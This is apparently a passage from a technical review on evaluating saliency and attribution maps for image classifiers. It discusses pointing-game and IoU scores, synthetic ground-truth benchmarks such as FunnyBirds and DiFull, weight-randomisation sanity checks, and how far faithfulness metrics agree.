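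IoU also depends on the threshold that turns the map into a region. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this for seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, with a ResNet-18 trained to recognise melanoma. Aksoy proposes computing the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the curve of IoU against threshold. The table shows five of the seven methods. XRAI is a version of Integrated Gradients that scores regions instead of pixels.

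| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME rises from fourth place at a threshold of 0.3 to first at 0.7, although its score does not change. It rises because the other methods' regions shrink as the threshold increases, and so does their overlap with the lesion. Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to diffuse maps. A simpler explanation is that LIME's maps had hardly any values between the thresholds, so they were already almost binary masks.

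The threshold matters, but Aksoy overstates its effect by writing that it can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. That figure comes from comparing the area under the curve with the IoU at one threshold, and is not a change in rank. For plain Integrated Gradients, the area is 33% lower than the IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 203% higher than the IoU at 0.7, yet the method ranks last at all three thresholds. The comparison is also slightly skewed because the curve covers a range of only 0.9, so a constant IoU of 0.157 gives an area of 0.141. This accounts for the whole 10% difference that Aksoy reports for LIME.

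With the area under the curve, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one threshold, but the result still depends on how a map's values are scaled. For example, squaring every value keeps the pixels in the same order but shrinks the region at each threshold.

Object size also affects IoU. Grad-CAM's area under the curve was 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones, which Aksoy describes as a 269% improvement. But a map that marked the whole image would have an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image, which by Aksoy's definitions is at most 0.07 for a small lesion and at least 0.14 for a large one. A good part of the improvement would therefore occur even without an explanation.

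### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the score a random point would get matters. The researchers tested 13 attribution methods on 8 backbones, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact outlines. For the pointing game, they drew the tightest box around each outline. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point should hit about 59% of the time. In their test, it hit 61% of the time.

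They also computed energy scores using the objects' outlines instead of their boxes. The objects cover 18% of the image on average, less than a third of the area of their boxes, so the random floor for this score is 0.18. They ran the energy test on only six methods, all gradient or CAM methods, and the table compares two of them.

| Backbone | Grad-CAM, pointing | VarGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
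|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

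Grad-CAM has a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows, but only about half of its maps' total value lies on the object. No method's share exceeds 0.60 on any of the eight backbones, and VarGrad's share equals or beats Grad-CAM's on five of them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance in the pointing game is largely an artefact of the bounding boxes.

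The boxes are only part of the reason. The second test replaces the box with an outline, but it also scores the whole map instead of its highest point, and some of a blurry map's value falls outside the object even if its peak is in the right place. Grad-CAM's maps on Swin-B are only 7 by 7 cells before enlargement, so they can't follow an outline closely. Running the original game on the outlines would separate the two effects, but the study does not include this test.

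Grad-CAM fails most clearly on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a method that needs less computation than softmax attention. Its pointing score drops to 0.70 on the smaller version and to 0.55, below the random floor, on the larger one. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's last grid of features was much flatter than Swin-B's. They suggest that linear attention spreads information across the whole image, so Grad-CAM's peak no longer lands on the object. They measured the flatness on only 20 images and did not test this hypothesis directly.

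Grad-CAM++ scores 0.97 on the pointing game with ResNet-50 but only 0.49 with ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every patch attends to every other, which makes the maps unstable. Its energy score on ViT-B/16 is still 0.44, more than twice the random floor, so a map's highest point can be worse than random even when the map as a whole highlights the object.

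A method's rank on one backbone poorly predicts its rank on another. The mean rank correlation between backbones was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48, and between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT it was only 0.17. Most of this instability comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Without them, the published pointing scores give a mean correlation of about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT rises to about 0.87. Near-ties lower the correlation further, since eight of the eleven methods tested on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92.

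Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of model size, because the backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. They used one random seed, and with eight backbones their statistical test could confirm only large differences. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad was the best method on average, but the test distinguished it only from the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

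On five of the backbones, 53 of the 55 pointing scores end in an even digit, such as 0.88 and 0.90. Scores from 50 images would show this pattern, while about half the scores from 1,000 images should end in an odd digit. If these scores do come from 50 images, a gap of 0.04 is a difference of two images. The collapse on EfficientViT would still be credible, because it appears on both versions and in the energy scores.

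Nishankar and colleagues also computed the faithfulness correlation. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, with no evidence of a difference between the methods (p = 0.57). They removed only 20 random sets of pixels per image, so removing more sets might reveal a difference. The study shows which maps land on the object but can't confirm that those maps are more faithful.

### When a miss is the right answer

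The main objection to all these scores is that they measure plausibility, so a map that marks the grass behind a cow counts as a miss even if the classifier did use the grass. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that the classifier uses something unexpected.

Two examples from Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem. Their map for "sink" peaked on the tap, and their map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They list both as failures and explain that the objects in each pair often appear together. But a classifier trained on such pictures may well recognise a sink by its tap, in which case the map is right. Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret a similar map this way. The map for "father" concentrated on the child, and they infer that the classifier's concept of a father depends on a child being present.

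The pointing game can also count a wrong explanation as a hit. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly depend on what the model has learned, so they may highlight the dog anyway. That would count as a hit, even though the snow caused the error.

Petsiuk and colleagues raise the objection themselves and give the usual reply. If a classifier has learned to rely on objects, a good explanation of it should score highly, and a map that misses the object is faulty. The reply is sound, but it requires evidence that the classifier does rely on the object.

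Sagemüller and Verdier take the high scores of existing methods as evidence that classifiers largely use the objects. This argument is partly circular, since it relies on the maps to justify a test of the maps. The evidence is weak on VOC, where always pointing at the centre of the image scores about 70%. It is stronger on COCO, where Grad-CAM scores about twice as high as pointing at the centre, because maps would be unlikely to find small, scattered objects so often if the network's response were unrelated to them.

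Without independent evidence, the objection can excuse almost any result. Sagemüller and Verdier's method scored 84.3% on 1,000 VOC images, compared with 90.5% for Grad-CAM. They suggest that their method's extra misses could reflect greater sensitivity to odd behaviour in the classifier. That may be true, but a method that produced worse maps would get the same score.

The reply works well for EfficientViT. The highest point of an occlusion map marks the region that lowered the output most when covered. That point lay inside the box on 96% of images for the smaller version and 88% for the larger. The classifier's output therefore usually depended on something in the box, so Grad-CAM's scores of 0.70 and 0.55 are much more likely to come from faults in its maps than from the classifier relying on the background.

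The pointing game is much less useful for ranking good methods. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 95% of images and on the background in the rest. A perfectly faithful method would score about 95%, while one that always pointed at the object would score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore mean a less faithful method, unless the evaluator knows where the evidence lies in each image. The grid pointing game is designed to provide this knowledge by combining pictures of different classes.

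## Can tests be built in which the right explanation is known?

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image tests that have a known correct explanation built in. Twelve specify whether a pixel matters but not how much. Only five work with an evaluator's own pictures, and all five tile several pictures into one image.

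### Image grids

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced the grid pointing game to test CoDA-Net, a network they had designed to supply its own maps. They arrange nine pictures of nine different classes in a 3 by 3 grid, make a map for each class in turn, and compute

grid score = (positive values in the target class's cell) / (positive values in the whole grid).

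A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its values evenly scores 1/9. The whole cell counts as the right answer, so a map that marks the grass behind a cow gets full credit. Böhle and colleagues used only the pictures that the model recognised most confidently, since a map can hardly locate a cow that the model would fail to recognise in a separate picture. CoDA-Net's own maps scored higher than those of any other method they tried on it.

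The game assumes that the other cells hold no evidence for the target class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. The grid has two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and the network classifies each dog correctly when it appears alone. But in the grid, the logit for one breed also depends on the other dog, so a faithful map that marks both dogs loses points.

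In DiFull, a test by Rao and colleagues, the network's convolutional layers process each of four pictures in a grid separately, and a separate classification head reads the features of each cell. Pixels in the other three cells can't affect a head's output, so an explanation of that output is wrong if it gives them any credit. Rao and colleagues also put pictures of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to catch methods that mark everything typical of the class whether or not the model used it.

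Grad-CAM wrongly marked both copies, because its weights are averages over the whole grid and don't distinguish the copy that affects the output from the one that doesn't. Layer-CAM, a variant without the averaging, did not make this mistake. RISE also assigned importance to disconnected cells, because a random mask that reveals the relevant picture also reveals parts of the others.

The gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull for the trivial reason that the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Even Guided Backpropagation passes, and a map that scattered its values at random within the correct cell would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check.

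Evaluators usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients to the pixels, so Integrated Gradients has more of the network to explain. The same study also found that, on the ordinary grid game, Integrated Gradients scored little better than chance at the pixels but about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's lead in such tests may therefore come from having less of the network to explain.

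Blurring can also close the gap. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients with a very wide filter, and the scores rose above those of Grad-CAM at the last layer. For example, in a grid of two cells with two pixels each, the target cell might have the values 5 and −4, and the other cell 4 and −5. The score is the target cell's share of the positive values, which is 5/9, or 0.56. Averaging within each cell changes both target pixels to 0.5 and both of the other pixels to −0.5, so the score becomes 1. Blurring also raised scores in ROAR, partly because of the shape of the removed area. Here it raises the score by using information already in the map, since the target cell's values add up to more than zero and the other cell's to less.

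LRP did best on the grid game at every layer, but only with settings that favour positive contributions. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network without changing what it computes can make LRP give high values to pixels that have no influence on the network's output.

### Synthetic scenes

Other researchers generate the images themselves. CLEVR-XAI (Arras et al., 2022) uses models that answer questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. According to a review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the questions are written so that the evaluator knows which objects matter. If the question is "What colour is the small metal cube?", the map should mark that cube. The scores include an energy score for the relevant objects and the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall on them.

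The question determines which object a person would need to look at, though, and the model may need others. To identify the small cube, it may have to compare it with a larger cube nearby. Whether the larger cube then belongs in the right explanation is debatable, and giving it no credit in the test means assuming that it doesn't.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures what the model uses instead of inferring it from the task. Its images show rendered cartoon birds with a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, each in several designs. The classes are 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations, chosen at random. Because the birds are rendered, the evaluator can remove a beak and show what was behind it, without having to fill in the missing pixels. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not out-of-distribution for the model. For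 these incomplete birds, every class that fits the remaining parts counts as correct.

To compare different types of explanation, Hesse and colleagues use each explanation to assign an importance to every part. For a saliency map, this can be the sum of the map's values within the part. A part counts as marked if its importance exceeds a certain share of the total. They then compute several scores.

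| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data check | How much of a set of parts that is enough to identify the class the map marks |
| Preservation check | How often the prediction stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
| Deletion check | How often the prediction changes when the marked parts are gone |
| Distractibility | How well the map avoids parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5% |
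| Single deletion | Whether the order of importance matches the effect of removing each part alone |
| Target sensitivity | Whether maps for two other classes each favour the parts that the bird shares with that class |

The first four combine into a completeness score, while single deletion measures what Hesse and colleagues call correctness. They rescale its rank correlation ρ to (1 + ρ)/2, so an importance order unrelated to the true order scores 0.5, and a score of 0.75 means a correlation of only 0.5.

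The study tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. BagNet, which adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, had the best overall score, followed by a version of LRP for vision transformers. Integrated Gradients was the best on average among methods that work on any model. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. All the methods were weak on correctness. They often found the right parts but couldn't reliably rank them by importance.

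The methods may not be the only reason for this. With only 50 of 2,592 combinations in use, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. The tail has the most designs, but only 8 other combinations differ from a given bird in the tail alone, so the chance that at least one of them is among the other 49 classes is about 14%. The chance is lower for the other parts. A good model can therefore usually identify a bird without any one part, and the order that a map must reproduce may depend on small differences in the logit. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real model need not do.

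*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. The images show the birds as white shapes on black, with 47 classes left after removing three that differed from others only in colour. A part's importance is again the fall in the model's output when that part is removed. The three metrics come from research on predicting where people look. Similarity measures the overlap between the map and the true importances, with 1 as a perfect score. AUC measures how well the map separates pixels that matter from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 as chance. KL divergence measures how far the distributions of the map and the true importances differ, so lower is better.

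| Method | Similarity | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME ranks last on similarity and first on the other two measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high AUC to a segmentation step, also used in KernelSHAP, that separates the bird from the black background before the model is run. So LIME finds the bird but doesn't distribute credit well among its parts. It may also benefit from hiding regions with black, because the evaluators remove parts the same way.

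Similarity can penalise an accurate map, because the test assigns the same true importance to every pixel in a part. If the model recognises a wing by its tip, a map that marks only the tip scores worse than one that fills in the whole wing. Even when the right answer is known, the evaluator still has to choose how to compare the map with it, and that choice can change which method scores best.

### Planted cues

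A compromise between drawn scenes and photographs is to add something artificial to real pictures. Yang and Kim did this in 2019 with BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods). They pasted objects, such as a dog, into photographs of scenes, such as a bedroom, and trained one model to name the object and another to name the scene. The dog should matter more to the object model. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) describe the scoring in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. The test averages a map's values over the pasted object, then over all correctly classified images. The model contrast score is the object model's average minus the scene model's. If the dog's average is 0.6 for the object model and 0.2 for the scene model, the score is 0.4.

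BAM assumes only that one model relies on the dog more than the other does, so it can't determine the dog's correct importance for either. A method that greatly overstates the dog's importance for both models can still have a good contrast score. A companion measure partly addresses this by comparing the scene model's maps with and without the dog. The maps should assign less importance to the region when the dog hides that part of the bedroom.

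In 2022, Zhou and colleagues made subtler changes to photographs of birds. According to the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, they blurred an area, changed its brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark, so that a classifier could reach high accuracy only by using the change. They then measured the share of the map's total that fell on the changed area.

In these tests the model needs only one feature to get the answer. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) also tests models that combine several. A model might, for example, identify a baseball bat from a player and a glove rather than from the bat itself. The test images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The labels follow one of seven rules. Two are simple, such as "1 if the large box is present", and five are complex,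 such as "1 if both boxes are present".

Kim and colleagues compute an energy score for the relevant objects in each image and count a score above 0.5 as a success. On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, in line with their results in the usual pointing game. On the complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT only just passed on average, and Grad-CAM did worse. Only a variant of LRP, on the rule about both boxes, succeeded on every combination of objects. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so its maps could not have shown a user which rule the model had learned.

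Even under the simple rules, irrelevant objects made the explanations less accurate. When a letter appeared beside the large box, some of the credit moved to the letter, although the model's answer did not depend on it.

The black background probably also accounts for part of the gap between methods. Black pixels have the value 0, so any method that multiplies by the pixel value gives them no credit. This gives Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input an advantage over the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, all four of which failed even on the simple rules.

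One of the complex rules shows that knowing the model's rule does not always fix the right map. If the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is there too, and otherwise 0. If the large box is absent, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for A. Two images without the small box give these outputs:

| Image | Output | Without the large box | Without the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
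| Large box and B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two answers are defensible for the first image. Kim and colleagues treat the large box as the right answer in both images, because it decides which half of the rule applies. The procedure used for FunnyBirds would assign no importance to either object in the first image, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

In the second image, the two approaches agree on the large box, so the methods' failure on images of this kind does not depend on how one defines importance. Of 15 variants tested, 13 had their lowest score under this rule on these images, and most gave more credit to the letter than to the box.

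### Does the model use the cue?

A model trained on images with a planted cue may not use that cue. Decoy MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits, has grey patches in the corners whose shade indicates the digit in training but is random in testing. The review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lists the shape of the digit as the correct explanation. That holds only for a model that has learned to ignore the patches, and ordinary training encourages a model to use them.

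High accuracy can be good evidence that a model uses a cue if that accuracy is impossible without the cue. Suppose a coin toss decides each image's label, and a watermark indicates the label. Without the watermark, the model can only guess. If it did not use the watermark on a fraction q of new images, its accuracy could be at most 1 − q/2. An accuracy of 99% therefore means that it used the watermark on at least 98% of them. This argument fails if the rest of the image also helps to predict the label, and it does not show which part of the watermark the model used.

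Kim and colleagues check more thoroughly that the model follows the rule. They sort their images into 12 groups, one for each combination of objects, and test the model on new images from every group that has a label under the rule. Pairs of groups differ in a single object, so a model that is right in all of them must respond to the objects as the rule says. Most accuracies were close to 100%, but for two of the complex rules, accuracy in the worst group was 90% and 91%. The model was not following the rule on the images it got wrong, so the explanation assumed to be right may not apply to them.

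FunnyBirds needs less of this checking because it takes the importances from the model's own responses. Hesse and colleagues still leave misclassified birds out of the synthetic data check, and for target sensitivity they use only birds for which removing a class's parts lowers that class's output more. DiFull needs no check because its guarantee comes from how the network is wired.

A less convincing approach is to check the right explanation against an attribution method. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) presents synthetic images in which each pixel has a set importance, and takes a close match with LIME's explanations as proof that these importances are correct. But such a dataset is supposed to judge methods like LIME, and the comparison would not reveal an error that LIME and the dataset shared.

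### From artificial images to photographs

Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control. When they tried real backgrounds and textured birds, the models learned to ignore these and the results hardly changed. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that when they placed their letters and boxes on photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst scores dropped well below 0.5, even for the simple rules.

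The difference may come from how the scores are calculated. Most of the FunnyBirds scores compare the bird's parts with each other, so credit given to the background has little effect on them, while in Kim and colleagues' score any credit there counts against the map.

Kim and colleagues suggest that their results give a rough, optimistic upper bound on how well a method would do in more complicated situations. This seems reasonable when the complication is clutter or complex rules, but it isn't guaranteed. A method with coarse maps could do better on photographs, many of which show one large object, than on their small box, which is only 4 pixels wide.

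Failures on these tests generally carry over to photographs better than successes do. If Grad-CAM marks a cell that provably had no influence, then it doesn't always mark only what the model used, and a user has to allow for the same mistake in a photograph with two similar animals. Success on cartoon birds doesn't show that a method will work on photographs, because photographs may contain difficulties that the birds lack.

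Some evidence suggests that rankings carry over as well. BagNet and a version of Integrated Gradients also stood out in Hesse and colleagues' single-deletion test on ImageNet, and taking absolute values made Integrated Gradients perform worse in both tests. However, the same three researchers designed both tests, and both tests give higher scores to maps that predict the effect of removing one piece at a time.

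Results from these tests may not hold for backbones that were not tested. In FunnyBirds, whether RISE or the gradient multiplied by the input ranked higher depended on the backbone. According to an overview by Nishankar and colleagues, CLEVR-XAI and Rao and colleagues' study cover only convolutional networks. FunnyBirds also includes a standard vision transformer, but none of the three includes the newer designs on which Grad-CAM's pointing scores fell sharply.

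### Randomising the weights

A negative control avoids the problem of transfer because it can use the same network and photographs that the evaluator cares about. The evaluator still doesn't know the right explanation, but knows that it should change when the network is changed. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of control in the test that Guided Backpropagation failed. They randomised the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

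The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but passing is a weak requirement. Kim and colleagues point out that methods that pass still fail in their simulations, and the plain gradient failed even on the simple rules.

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures similarity. Suppose a map has the values 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 before the change and −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 afterwards. The rank correlation is −1, so the map has reversed. If the evaluator takes absolute values first, the correlation is +1 and the map appears unchanged. Sundararajan and Taly raised this objection in 2018 in defence of Integrated Gradients. They added that pixels with the same colour as the baseline get zero whatever the weights, which makes the maps look more alike. Once they allowed for both effects, the maps of the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

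In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the result of a sanity check can also depend on the task. If each picture shows one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object. Their maps will then look similar even if the attribution method is faithful to both networks. Using some specially designed tasks, Yona and Greenfeld showed that part of the original verdict may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

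In 2023 Binder and colleagues identified two more problems with the test, which particularly affect rankings. A map of random values does very well because it is different every time. When only the upper layers are randomized, the lower ones still respond most strongly to the same places, so even a faithful map should keep some of its old shape. A method whose maps change more is therefore not necessarily better.

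*Sanity Checks Revisited*, published by Hedström and colleagues in the same year, proposes two versions of the test aimed at repairing it. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) applies SmoothGrad's averaging before comparing the maps, to reduce the effect of random fluctuations. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps. It measures complexity by entropy, which is high when a map's values are spread over many different levels. If the entropy rises from 4 to 5, the score is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25.

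This version gives no credit to two methods that ignore the network. An edge detector scores 0 because it produces the same map for both networks, and a generator of pure noise scores 0 on average because its maps are equally complex for both. The version assumes that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one. That is plausible when the trained network relies on a few clear features, but less so when it uses evidence from all over the image, since a faithful map would then already be complex and its complexity could rise only a little.

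## Do the metrics agree with one another?

Tests with a known correct answer cover few of the networks and photographs that people care about, so most rankings of attribution methods are still based on other metrics. Studies that compare these metrics usually find that they do not rank the methods in a similar order, which suggests that not all of them measure faithfulness well.

### Reliability and validity

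*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows two terms from psychological testing. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. Bathroom scales that always show 5 kg too much are reliable but not valid. Researchers can't check a metric's validity directly on an ordinary network, because they don't know the correct saliency maps. They can check its reliability, which they treat as a precondition for validity.

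One check is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement between the rankings for different images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

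They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. The four attribution methods were the absolute gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. A Sobel edge detector served as a control. They computed the AOPC over the first 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, in both MoRF and LeRF order. They also computed the faithfulness estimate, which replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in output with the map's values. The table shows alpha for two fills.

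| Metric | Mean colour | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Even at the highest alpha, 0.48, the rankings disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Part of that consistency came from the edge detector, which reliably ranked low under MoRF. Alpha for MoRF was still rising slowly at 100 pixels, so rankings based on a complete deletion curve might be somewhat more consistent.

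Alpha can be low even when a metric is sound, because the best method may differ from image to image. For instance, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to black pixels, so it may explain a white cat better than a black one. Whether the metric is wrong or the best method varies, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

Other metrics can be much more consistent. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, used mosaics of four pictures, much like those in the grid pointing game but with two pictures of the target class. Their basic score, precision, is again the share of a map's positive values that falls on the target pictures. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet, though with the smaller VGG-11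 it stayed below 0.6. But a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel, from which a user would learn almost nothing.

### When the ranking turns upside down

Tomsett and colleagues found that MoRF and LeRF ranked the methods in opposite orders. With MoRF, the gradient multiplied by the input came first with one fill, and DeepSHAP came first with the other. With LeRF, deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector did best, even though the edge detector uses no information about the network. DeepSHAP came third, and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

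LeRF and MoRF may disagree for two reasons. LeRF gives good scores to maps that resemble edge drawings, because these maps assign low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. MoRF gives the same maps poor scores, because replacing all the pixels along an edge with one colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible.

The other cause is the treatment of negative values. DeepSHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input mark some pixels as evidence against the class, and LeRF removes these first. Removing them should raise the output, but the network already gave 59% of the test images a confidence above 0.99, which left almost no room for an increase. Both methods did worse than random removal on LeRF across all the images, but better on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

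*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) found a similar reversal between deletion and insertion rankings. It compared six explanation methods on three CIFAR-10 models: an ordinary ResNet-18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty in its weights. The rank correlations between deletion and insertion, calculated from the published rankings, are −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. For the ordinary model, Integrated Gradients was best on deletion and worst on insertion, while Grad-CAM was the reverse.

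They applied Grad-CAM, unusually, to the first convolutional layer instead of the last. The reversal remains without Grad-CAM, with correlations of −0.7, −0.9 and −0.5 across the other five methods. Both tests used the mean colour as the fill, and insertion from the same fill is equivalent to LeRF deletion, so the reversal looks like the effect Tomsett and colleagues found.

In the RISE results, however, deletion and insertion rank all four methods in the same order on both networks. Those methods all produce fairly smooth or blocky maps, whereas most maps in the two CIFAR-10 studies are grainy. The two scores may therefore agree better when the maps being compared have a similar texture.

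Nielsen and colleagues conclude that deletion and insertion may not be reliable, and propose EvalAttAI, a metric that removes nothing from the image. It repeatedly adds a small multiple of the explanation map to the image and records how fast the model's accuracy falls. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad scored best. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which a tiny change to the image affects the output most, so the metric inherently favours gradient maps. More consistent results on EvalAttAI are therefore not evidence that it has identified the most faithful method.

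### Which scores go together

Tomsett and colleagues also compared the metrics image by image. For each method, they computed the rank correlation between two metrics' scores on the same 10,000 maps.

| Scores compared | Gradient | Gradient × input | Deep Taylor | DeepSHAP | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness estimate and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
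| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| MoRF with two different fills | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The signs of the correlations are easy to misread because a low LeRF score is good, and Tomsett and colleagues don't appear to have reversed it. If they didn't, the small negative values in the second row indicate weak agreement, while the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that images with good MoRF scores tended to have bad LeRF scores. This may be because the output falls quickly for some images whichever pixels are removed first. The paper's main conclusion holds either way, since most of the correlations are weak and they differ greatly from method to method.

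They stress that testing one network on one dataset can show that such metrics can be unreliable, but not that they always are. A broader study, *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random values, a Sobel filter and a fixed bright spot in the centre. It used 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third.

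To find redundant metrics, they used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of maps two metrics put in the same order. Twelve kinds of map make 66 pairs, so two metrics can order at most three pairs differently and still meet their threshold of 0.9. No two faithfulness metrics met it, and no two were even significantly correlated on all three networks. On ImageNet, the faithfulness estimate agreed fairly well with faithfulness correlation, at 0.82 and 0.73.

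The dummy maps test the metrics more directly because none of them is designed to find the pixels that matter to the network. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three of them low. Pixel flipping, a version of deletion, gave random maps a good rank on ResNet-50. One metric that rewards steadily rising output ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on another. Legitimate differences in what counts as a good explanation can't account for these results.

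Metrics can also disagree because they use different parts of the map. Fresz and colleagues computed specificity as the negative share of the total absolute value on the non-target pictures. Suppose a map puts 90 units of positive value on the target pictures, and 10 positive units and 1 negative unit on the others. Its precision, the share of positive value that falls on the target pictures, is 90/100, or 0.90, but its specificity is only 1/11, or 0.09. B-cos, a type of network that supplies its own maps, showed this pattern because it produces hardly any negative values. Both scores are correct, but reading only one could give the wrong impression of the method.

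### Twenty metrics on 27 models

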